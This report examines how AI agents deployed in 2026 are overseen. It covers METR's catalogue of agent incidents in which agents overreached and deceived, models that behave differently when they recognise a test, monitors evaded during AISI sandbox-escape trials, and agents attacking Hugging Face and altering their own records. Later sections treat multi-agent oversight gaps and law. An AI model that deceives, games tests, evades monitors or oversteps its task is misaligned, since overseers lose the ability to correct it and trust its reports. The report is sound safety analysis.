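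In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn write that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally. Such monitors may share the agents' blind spots. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside the developer and test its claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use and would detect a rogue deployment. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

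METR has already done something similar on a larger scale. Its Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main finding, that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal 'rogue deployment'". METR uses "rogue deployment" to mean a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge.

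The evidence includes a count of incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

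METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

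This conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because people had to notice an incident before METR could list it, so the list can't include any that monitoring would have missed. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. Readers also can't infer a rate from the 44 incidents, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept only those that looked most interesting after a quick review. Anthropic's models probably feature so heavily because Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of their failures.

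### Tests that miss the behaviour, and models that recognise tests

Even a model that passes every release test may misbehave later in a situation the tests didn't include. Suppose a model turns harmful in one of every 10,000 situations. A test of 1,000 random situations has about a 10% chance of including a harmful one, while a million runs in ordinary use would include about 100. At OpenAI, the trigger seems to have been largely a task that no agent could solve honestly, which few people would think to include in a test of good behaviour.

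More testing would help with rare triggers, but much less if the model can tell that it is being tested. Schneier gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. The cheating went undetected for years, until 2015. Schneier argues that an AI system could find the same trick by itself, unless someone had thought to rule it out.

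Models now very often consider whether they are being tested. In AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model can consider whether it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. Anthropic has a stricter measure, which examines the model's internal workings for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how the behaviour changed or by how much. Without this information, readers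 can't tell how much to discount the company's safety assessment.

Models may cheat less when they know they are being tested, as one small experiment suggests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, on a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, covered one task and used an unusually blunt hint, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is real, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would have understated its cheating on this task by a factor of almost five.

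A model that thinks it is being tested may also behave worse than it would in real use, because it believes nothing is at stake. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because the model's reasons for believing in the simulation were so poor. Suspicion sometimes seems to make little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 simulated laboratory runs, and it hid its interference in 7 of those 12 and 4 of the other 8.

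Monitoring models in real use could catch what tests miss, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can only catch plans that appear there, and models have less need to write them down than they used to.

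AISI also asked models to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Including the 64% of trials in which it refused, Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in about 16% of all trials. The version tested had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the cases in which getting out took the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

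### Stopping one instance leaves its copies

Stopping an agent ends its run but doesn't change the model, so later runs can go wrong in the same way. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI. If AISI had stopped only those nine agents and started another 43 runs under the same conditions, it could have expected unauthorised actions in about nine of the new runs.

Finding every rogue instance is also hard when there are many. Suppose a developer has to find 700 of them, and its search has an independent 99% chance of detecting each one. It will miss seven on average, and its chance of finding them all is less than one in a thousand. Halting every job at once avoids this problem because the developer doesn't need to identify the rogue instances. But it also stops all the honest agents, and it works only where the developer has custody.

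Agents can also leave material behind when they are stopped. At both OpenAI and AISI, later agents used messages, accounts or other material from runs that had already ended. After stopping the agents, a developer has to remove this material and then correct the model. Otherwise, the next instances will start with the same tendency and perhaps some of the same tools.

### How misbehaviour spreads between instances

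Copies of a model share their weights from the start, but they can also influence each other while they run. An agent normally does this by passing on text, such as a message, a shared file or an entry in a common memory, not by changing another agent's weights. The influence lasts as long as the other agent keeps reading the text.

Experiments so far suggest that this kind of spread happens but can be controlled. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) found that a bias planted in one agent could travel through a small network of agents, weakening along the way but not disappearing. Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose work Anderson cites, have so far found the spread of misaligned ideas easy to mitigate. These findings are compatible because a bias or idea can persist when nobody acts against it and still be easy to suppress. It is less clear that mitigation would stay easy with more capable agents,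 or with agents from several operators who would all have to adopt it.

Blocking bad messages would not help when agents reach the same harmful idea separately, the other route Anderson describes. The Hugging Face attack may have involved both routes. The messages gave the agents a plan, but the agents had already been trying to cheat, so it's hard to say whether the messages also gave them a motive.

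Misbehaviour can also spread through training, more slowly but with more lasting effects. When training rewards misbehaviour, as it did with unauthorised collaboration at OpenAI, every later copy of the model has the same tendency, and no filter on messages between running agents would catch it.

### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents tend to develop more ambitious goals through formation, drift and selection, even if no agent initially aims to gain power. A group forms because agents with modest aims, such as passing a test, can help one another. Its goals then drift as members pass on work and newcomers take the current project for granted. Finally, selection favours groups with ambitious goals, because they have more reason to seek members and resources, and the groups that gain the most of both last longest.

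Formation has good evidence behind it. Agents at OpenAI built a working organisation from scratch, and rebuilt it within two days of losing it.

The evidence for drift is harder to interpret. The agents' methods became far more ambitious, going from a request for a missing file to an attack on another company, but for most of them the final aim of getting full marks on a task barely changed. Anderson's argument would be stronger if agents had gone on to seek access or computing power unrelated to their tasks.

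A group can still do a lot of damage in pursuit of a small aim. The intruders at Hugging Face were mostly trying to find out how a grader worked, but that made little difference to the company.

Researchers have mostly predicted selection rather than observed it. To observe it, they would need many rogue groups over a long period, with some dying out and others growing, but so far they have had only a few groups, which lasted days or weeks. There are hints of selection within groups. The agent that handed out so much of the work on OpenAI's board had an unusually large budget, and in Shen and colleagues' consultancies, the agents willing to go along came to dominate.

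But groups can also become more cautious, as the wary Claude agent in *Agents of Chaos* and the truces between Mythos 5 agents showed. The direction probably depends on the model, the task and which agents happen to speak up, but nobody has measured this for groups that were already rogue.

Developers can also interrupt the process, because selection takes time and the groups at OpenAI depended on runs that ended and on a message board that staff could erase. Developers could not interrupt a group in these ways if it kept its own memory and computers.

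### Could a rogue agent survive on its own?

To survive independently for long, an AI system would need a copy of its weights, computers powerful enough to run them, a way to pay for or otherwise keep those computers, and the ability to withstand attempts to shut it down. No system is known to have managed this.

The published assessments agree, but they are becoming dated. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's December 2025 trends report, reports no evidence at that time of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. In its Frontier Risk Report, which covered models from February and March 2026, METR judged that making a rogue deployment withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities agents had shown. Since then, agents have attacked Hugging Face and developers have released several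 stronger models, though Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in October.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack were far from independent. They ran on computing power that OpenAI paid for, and their campaign faded when many of their runs ended. They could enter other people's machines, but that is much easier than keeping a large model running there while the owners try to remove it.

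Openly released weights remove the first obstacle, because an agent doesn't need to steal them. A careless or anonymous operator can remove the next two by supplying a computer and paying the bills. The agent would not be independent, because its operator could still switch it off. But to everyone else it might look much the same as an independent agent. It did to the matplotlib maintainer, who had to deal with an agent's attack and had nobody obvious to ask to stop it.

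## What goes unseen when many operators run many agents?

The matplotlib maintainer could read everything the agent published but none of its instructions or reasoning. Whoever set the agent up could have read both, but may never have done so. Such gaps multiply as more operators run more agents. Sometimes another company holds the missing information and could share it. In other cases nobody collects it, or there is too much for anyone to read.

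### Two records of one failed deal

When two operators' agents make a deal, each operator has a record of its own agent's reasoning but can't see the other's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives an invented example. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent agree on an order for coffee, quantity 18, delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent takes this to mean 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent 18 crates on 3 July.

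Suppose the agents make this deal in February and nobody notices the difference. The two companies' records might then look like this:

| Date | Buyer's record | Supplier's record |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ordered 18 bags for 7 March | Accepted an order for 18 crates on 3 July |
| 7 March | Delivery did not arrive | Nothing due |
| 8 March | Complained; supplier falsely claimed to be on schedule | Told the buyer, correctly, that the order was on schedule |
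| 3 July | Refused 18 crates that nobody had ordered | Delivered on time; buyer refused the goods |

If each company investigates, it will find that its own agent behaved properly and that the other company's agent lied or broke the contract. To settle the matter, they would need to compare how each agent interpreted the order, but each company keeps that part of its records private. Sharing the messages between the agents won't help, because both companies already have them.

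This dispute would be easy to prevent. Stating a price would probably have exposed the confusion between bags and crates, and the companies could have agreed on a date format. Some disputes are also easy to explain from one side. In another of the report's examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer's records fully explain the mistake, but the seller can't see them, so the deal looks valid to the seller.

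Harm is hardest to investigate when no single step was wrong. Reid and colleagues point out that an investigation can fail because the record has gaps, because the decisive step is hard to find in a complete record, or because the harm came from many reasonable actions and there was no decisive step. Joining two companies' records fills the gaps and may help investigators find the decisive step, but it doesn't help when there was no such step.

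Deals in which both sides use agents still seem uncommon. Reid and colleagues report that agents made by the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but that humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Divided records are already a problem outside trade, however. During the Hugging Face attack, the victim could see an intruder but not whose it was, while OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but didn't know that it described an attack on another company.

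### Who could see the whole

Whether anyone can combine the two halves depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Who could see the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, under shared rules | Whoever runs the shared system, if the rules allow it |
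| Open environment | No common authority | Nobody, by default |

A company whose coding agents work on its own private code is in the first tier. It can read every agent's record and stop every agent, though it may still have to piece together a decision that several agents made. Even a complete view doesn't guarantee a quick correction. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, were organising an event when one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

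An online marketplace where several companies' agents trade is in the second tier. Reid and colleagues compare this tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both follow a common framework. The marketplace's operator can see all the prices and offers, so it could notice sellers raising prices together. It can't see the sellers' reasoning unless the marketplace's rules require them to share it, and sellers that profit from collusion have little reason to share it voluntarily.

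In the third tier, agents meet on the open internet without a shared contract or platform. Each operator can restrict its own agent and treat every other agent as untrustworthy. But if a harmful pattern develops across the whole population of agents, nobody is responsible for looking for it or has the access needed to find it.

A company can change tiers without changing its software. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company now has a multi-agent system that it only partly governs. It may not know this, since it cannot force the customer's agent to identify itself.

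The tiers sort deployments, but Reid and colleagues don't estimate how many fall into each. As of mid-2026, the companies they consulted rarely connected agents on purpose. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the report and published a summary under the same title, concedes that none of the failures is entirely new, but says agents make them faster and larger and leave people fewer chances to step in.

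### Who is behind an agent?

An investigator who wants the other half of a record must first find out who holds it. An agent may involve at least four parties: the developer of the model, the company that built a product around it, the operator, and the person who gave the instruction. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents from templates. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the template, and the business chooses the settings. A change in a database can start a run without anyone asking for it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither HubSpot nor the business can fully see what the other contributed.

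The Index, the latest edition of a survey of what developers publish about their agents, covers 30 widely used products as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were much larger for safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. Several of the findings concern whether outsiders can recognise an agent or judge how safe it is:

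| What developers document | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No default practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Stable identifiers that a website can check | 7 |
| Identification that resembles an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| A digital signature on each request | 1 |
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |

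The signature is the strongest of these forms of identification, because a website can use it to confirm which product sent a request. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had one. The signature doesn't identify the customer, though, so the website would still have to ask OpenAI who was responsible.

These figures cover what developers publish, which may be less than what they do. Staufer and colleagues used only public documents and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments. Some products have probably changed since then.

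Most of the available safety information is about models, and only four of the 30 agents had their own safety report. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer argues that information about models leaves out much of what matters, because an agent's planning, tools and memory also affect its safety. An operator that reads a reassuring report on Claude or GPT may still know little about the agent it has bought.

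Some companies dispute that agents should have to identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that such assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for a user. That argument is reasonable for one user and one page, but weaker when one person can send hundreds of assistants at once, since few people could send that many human assistants.

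Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows that an agent's name can reveal little about who runs it or who wrote its posts. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could connect its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. They treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities, although a person may have good reasons to run many agents, and the researchers may have failed to identify some of the people. A clearer problem was that Moltbook, for a time, let anyone edit existing posts without proving who they were. Readers therefore couldn't be sure that the agent named on a post had written it, or that earlier readers had seen the same text.

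Moltbook could have checked its own users, but nobody can do this for the whole internet. A company can vouch for its own agents but has little reason to vouch for anyone else's. Agents that people run on their own computers have no company to vouch for them. Payments are a partial exception. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Reid and colleagues list it among the early deployments in the third tier, where identification covers only those who choose to adopt a common standard.

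A single company can also lose track of which of its agents did what. If ten agents share an account, the records may show which account deleted a file but not which agent did it or who asked it to. The company can fix this on its own by giving each agent its own account and a named owner.

### One real alert in 112

Even an operator with complete records and clear identities has to decide which runs to look at. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that agents complete a million runs a day and that 10 of the runs are truly bad. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. The day's alerts are then:

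- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- real alerts: 9
- share of alerts that are real: 9 / 1,009, or about one in 112.

This monitor is excellent by most standards, but if a person needs ten minutes to check an alert, checking them all takes 168 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the number of alerts but let more bad runs through. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless runs but caught 6 bad runs instead of 9, about one alert in 18 would be real, and it would miss four bad runs a day instead of one.

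Dividing the work among operators makes it look easier than it is. If 1,000 operators each have 1,000 of these runs, each operator gets about one alert a day, which anyone can check, but a real one only about every 111 days. By then, the person checking may have learned to expect a false alarm. Reid and colleagues describe this happening when people come to trust the automated system too much, or get so tired of repeated requests that they approve them by reflex.

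The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because operators can rank alerts by potential harm and check the worst first. A large incident would also stand out. If 700 agents misbehaved on the same day and the monitor caught 90% of them, there would be 630 extra alerts, and more than a third of that day's alerts would be real. An operator running all 700 agents would notice the jump at once. But if each agent had a different operator, most operators would see only one more alert than usual.

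### When 500 agents make the same request

Some harmful patterns would not trigger any alerts, because no single agent does anything wrong. For example, an agent might ask a small bank to move its user's savings elsewhere. The user has approved this, so a monitor is right to allow it. But if 500 agents with 500 different operators make the same request within ten minutes, they might start a run on the bank, even though each is serving its user.

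Only the bank sees all 500 requests, but it may not know why they came. The agents may have read the same false news story, or they may run on one model that draws the same conclusion from a true story. The model's developer could find out by comparing its customers' runs, if its contracts allow that. If the agents use models from three developers, each developer sees only some of the requests. The pattern could also be innocent, since many people move their savings after a cut in interest rates. Telling the difference requires information from both the bank and the developers.

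An assessment cited by Reid and colleagues counted 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts on Moltbook. Sixty of these were duplicate posts from one source. A company whose agent came across one of them would have seen a single strange post and missed the pattern, while Moltbook could have seen all 60.

People can exploit this blind spot. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had split harmful work into parts that each looked harmless. The model's developer is usually in the best position to notice because it can compare requests from different accounts, though it can't compare them with requests to other developers' models.

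Banks have long had a similar problem with fraud rings that move between them. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks shared patterns, but not customers' data, to improve fraud detection. This suggests that companies can sometimes find a common pattern without opening their records to each other. Fraud is an easier case, though, because every bank loses money to it and wants to find it.

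Operators can also miss patterns across incidents. If 20 operators each see the same odd failure once, each may dismiss it as a fluke. Public databases would help only if operators reported such failures, and Reid and colleagues find that these databases mostly contain harms that are already public. Operators have little incentive to publish a failure they caught in time, even though another operator might need to know about it.

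### The cost of reading the records

A full investigation costs much more than checking an alert. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days on about 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, investigating all 1,009 alerts in the illustration would cost about $310,000 a day. Most alerts would need far less work, since many of the investigators' transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Still, few operators could afford even one investigation on this scale.

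The investigators also had help that an outsider normally wouldn't get. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and by the third visit OpenAI had raised their text-processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. Even so, they could not collect everything, because the agents had passed some files to each other through outside services that OpenAI's records did not fully cover.

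Wijk and colleagues had the records but found them hard to understand. They at first thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. The agents often seemed to understand very terse messages immediately, perhaps because most of the agents were copies of one model working on similar tasks.

The AI readers that did most of the analysis were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people then had to check. Wijk and colleagues think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they add that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

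One error is particularly worrying for monitoring. An agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description, and the AI reader that summarised the incident did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because other agents had approved the change.

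### Monitors that share the agent's errors

Both readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches has had the same training, so it may accept the same bad arguments. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only 33% of the time. The errors were most alike among the largest and most accurate models, which operators are most likely to choose as monitors.

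Shared errors matter more for a monitor than this average suggests, because bad runs are not a random sample. Suppose 5 of the 10 bad runs in the illustration happened because the model misunderstood what it had permission to do. If the monitor is a copy of that model, it may well misunderstand the permission in the same way when it reads the record, and pass all five. The same monitor might catch 90% of bad runs on test examples written by people, because those examples would not depend on the model's misunderstandings. Gradient Institute adds that the failure would look like success, since the agent and the monitor would agree.

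A copy can still be useful. In AISI's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 attacked targets even though, when researchers asked it directly, it said such an attack would harm real people. A second copy whose only task was to look for harm might have objected. So copies are probably better at catching an agent that ignores what it knows than one that is mistaken. The investigators' experience with GPT-5.6 Sol fits the concern about shared errors but doesn't prove it, because they did not report giving the same transcripts to another developer's model. Any model might start to adopt an agent's viewpoint after reading millions of words of the agent's reasoning.

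Using several monitors helps only if they differ, and an operator may not be able to tell whether they do. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents in the Index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, except those from Chinese developers with their own models. Two operators that buy monitoring from different companies, or one operator that buys from two companies for safety, could easily end up relying on the same underlying model.

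### Oversight that weakens without anyone noticing

Monitors also depend on features of today's models that developers may change. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken, based on the research literature and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, groups the evidence that overseers rely on into four kinds: a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, its actions, and its communication with other AI systems.

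UK AISI thinks existing oversight methods largely work for today's systems. But they work partly by luck, because models happen to reason in text that people can read and have had only a limited ability to game tests. Taylor and colleagues expect these advantages to shrink unless developers act to keep them, and they don't think newer methods, such as examining a model's internal workings, are ready to replace the existing ones.

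For groups of agents, the most important change may be in how they remember and communicate. At present they mostly store memories and send messages as text, which people can read. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems might store memories as lists of numbers that people can't interpret, or keep changing their own weights between sessions. If agents began to exchange information in such forms, two operators could combine their records perfectly and still not know what their agents had agreed. Reid and colleagues add that this could happen even if agents weren't trying to hide anything, since shorthand could spread simply because it saves time.

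These are forecasts, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether models that reason without readable text will replace today's models and whether scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. But the institute's later tests have already shown some of the decline, in models that solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

UK AISI warns that some of this loss could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. Operators are even less likely to notice. If a developer releases an update that makes a model's reasoning less informative, then on the same day every operator that monitors this reasoning loses some of its ability to detect problems, without having changed anything. The only visible sign might be fewer alerts, which operators could mistake for fewer problems.

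## Do laws and company rules reach beyond the single model?

If operators can't tell that their oversight has weakened, a law could require someone else to watch for it. The main laws on *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable models, impose duties on the companies that develop them. Some of these laws now cover a developer's internal deployment, and the EU's rules list interaction between AI systems as a source of risk. But no one has a clear duty to prevent harm that two companies' agents cause together.

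| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties? | A model on the EU market | A model and, for most duties, the developer's revenue | Same as California |
| Do they cover internal deployment? | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Do they cover interaction between companies' models? | As a risk for each developer to consider | No specific duty | No specific duty |
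| Who must report an incident? | The developer, within 2 to 15 days | The developer, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer, normally within 72 hours |
| Who can order a stop? | The European Commission | Nobody, under this law | Nobody, under this law |
| When do they apply? | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

### The EU considers interaction, one developer at a time

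The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build from them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

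These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A reform in July 2026 left them in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the reform postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Those rules will now apply from 2027 and 2028.

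Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", but developers who sign the code agree to consider the software that others may build around a model and the computing power it may have in use. A developer that expects customers to give its model a payment account can't assess the model only as a chatbot.

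An appendix to the Code goes further than any other frontier AI rule discussed here. Its list of model tendencies that can create systemic risk includes colluding, miscoordinating and coming into conflict with other AI systems, the same three failures that Hammond and colleagues distinguish. Developers must take these tendencies into account when they identify a model's risks, and the other systems are not limited to copies of their own model.

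But the Code lets developers choose which scenarios to study and doesn't require them to test a model against a competitor's. They could run such tests on released models, since anyone can pay to use them. The danger must also be systemic, so the Code would probably not cover two agents that ruin one small supplier, even if they colluded to do it.

Another provision requires a developer to reassess its safety framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks of its own models have become unacceptable, even if the incident involved "similar models" made by another company. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a developer with equally persistent agents would have had reason to check whether its own safeguards were adequate.

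The Act and the Code only partly cover internal deployment. The Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, including during development, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. But the Act's duties depend on the model reaching the market, and they generally do not cover a model that a company uses purely for its own internal processes. They may therefore not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

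After a serious incident, the developer must report the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Because the relevant information is, in the Code's words, "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented", developers must keep records in advance. But the Code can't give one developer access to another company's records.

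The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a strong power against a flaw that every copy shares, but it is clumsy when two agents are harmful only in combination, because stopping one pairing would mean taking a model away from all its users.

### California and New York count single incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law relies on these companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

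SB 53 covers internal deployment more clearly than the EU's rules do. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of this risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits how far the state laws reach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that both laws tie the term to a single incident. In California, the incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If agents caused 10,000 separate losses of $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

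Even a large harm counts only if the model also helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If two honest agents misunderstood each other and shut down a port for a month, the harm could cost more than $1 billion and still not count, because neither agent did any of these things. The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially.

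The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack meets this definition. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the attack could only be the fourth kind. Some agents altered their own records in a test that was not designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI did not see any of these changes affect the logs its monitors read. A developer could therefore argue in good faith that it did not have to report such a break-in. Singer and colleagues say that one of California's remaining tasks is to make sure the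 government receives enough information about serious incidents.

One provision lets members of the public, not just developers, report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer to notice. But the victim often wouldn't know which model was involved.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended act defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

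New York's law may be easier to extend. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, whose failures can spread from one firm to another. It could perhaps ask developers for more information about interactions, but it can't use this law to regulate companies that merely use agents.

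### Company thresholds come close to groups in one area

Developers' safety frameworks mostly base safeguards on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", and its September 2025 version extended some reviews to large internal deployments. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now publishes regular risk reports that also cover its internal use of models.

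OpenAI's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, explains how the company meets the laws in California and the EU. Its risk process covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for practices that go beyond its legal duties.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company had also paused training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A developer can stop its own work faster than most regulators could stop it. But nobody outside OpenAI ordered the pause,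 and the company decided when to resume.

The closest thing to a threshold for a group of agents is the one for AI research in OpenAI's 2025 framework. One sign of "Critical" self-improvement is that AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. One running copy of a model would be unlikely to manage this, but many agents working together might, so the threshold applies to what a whole deployment achieves.

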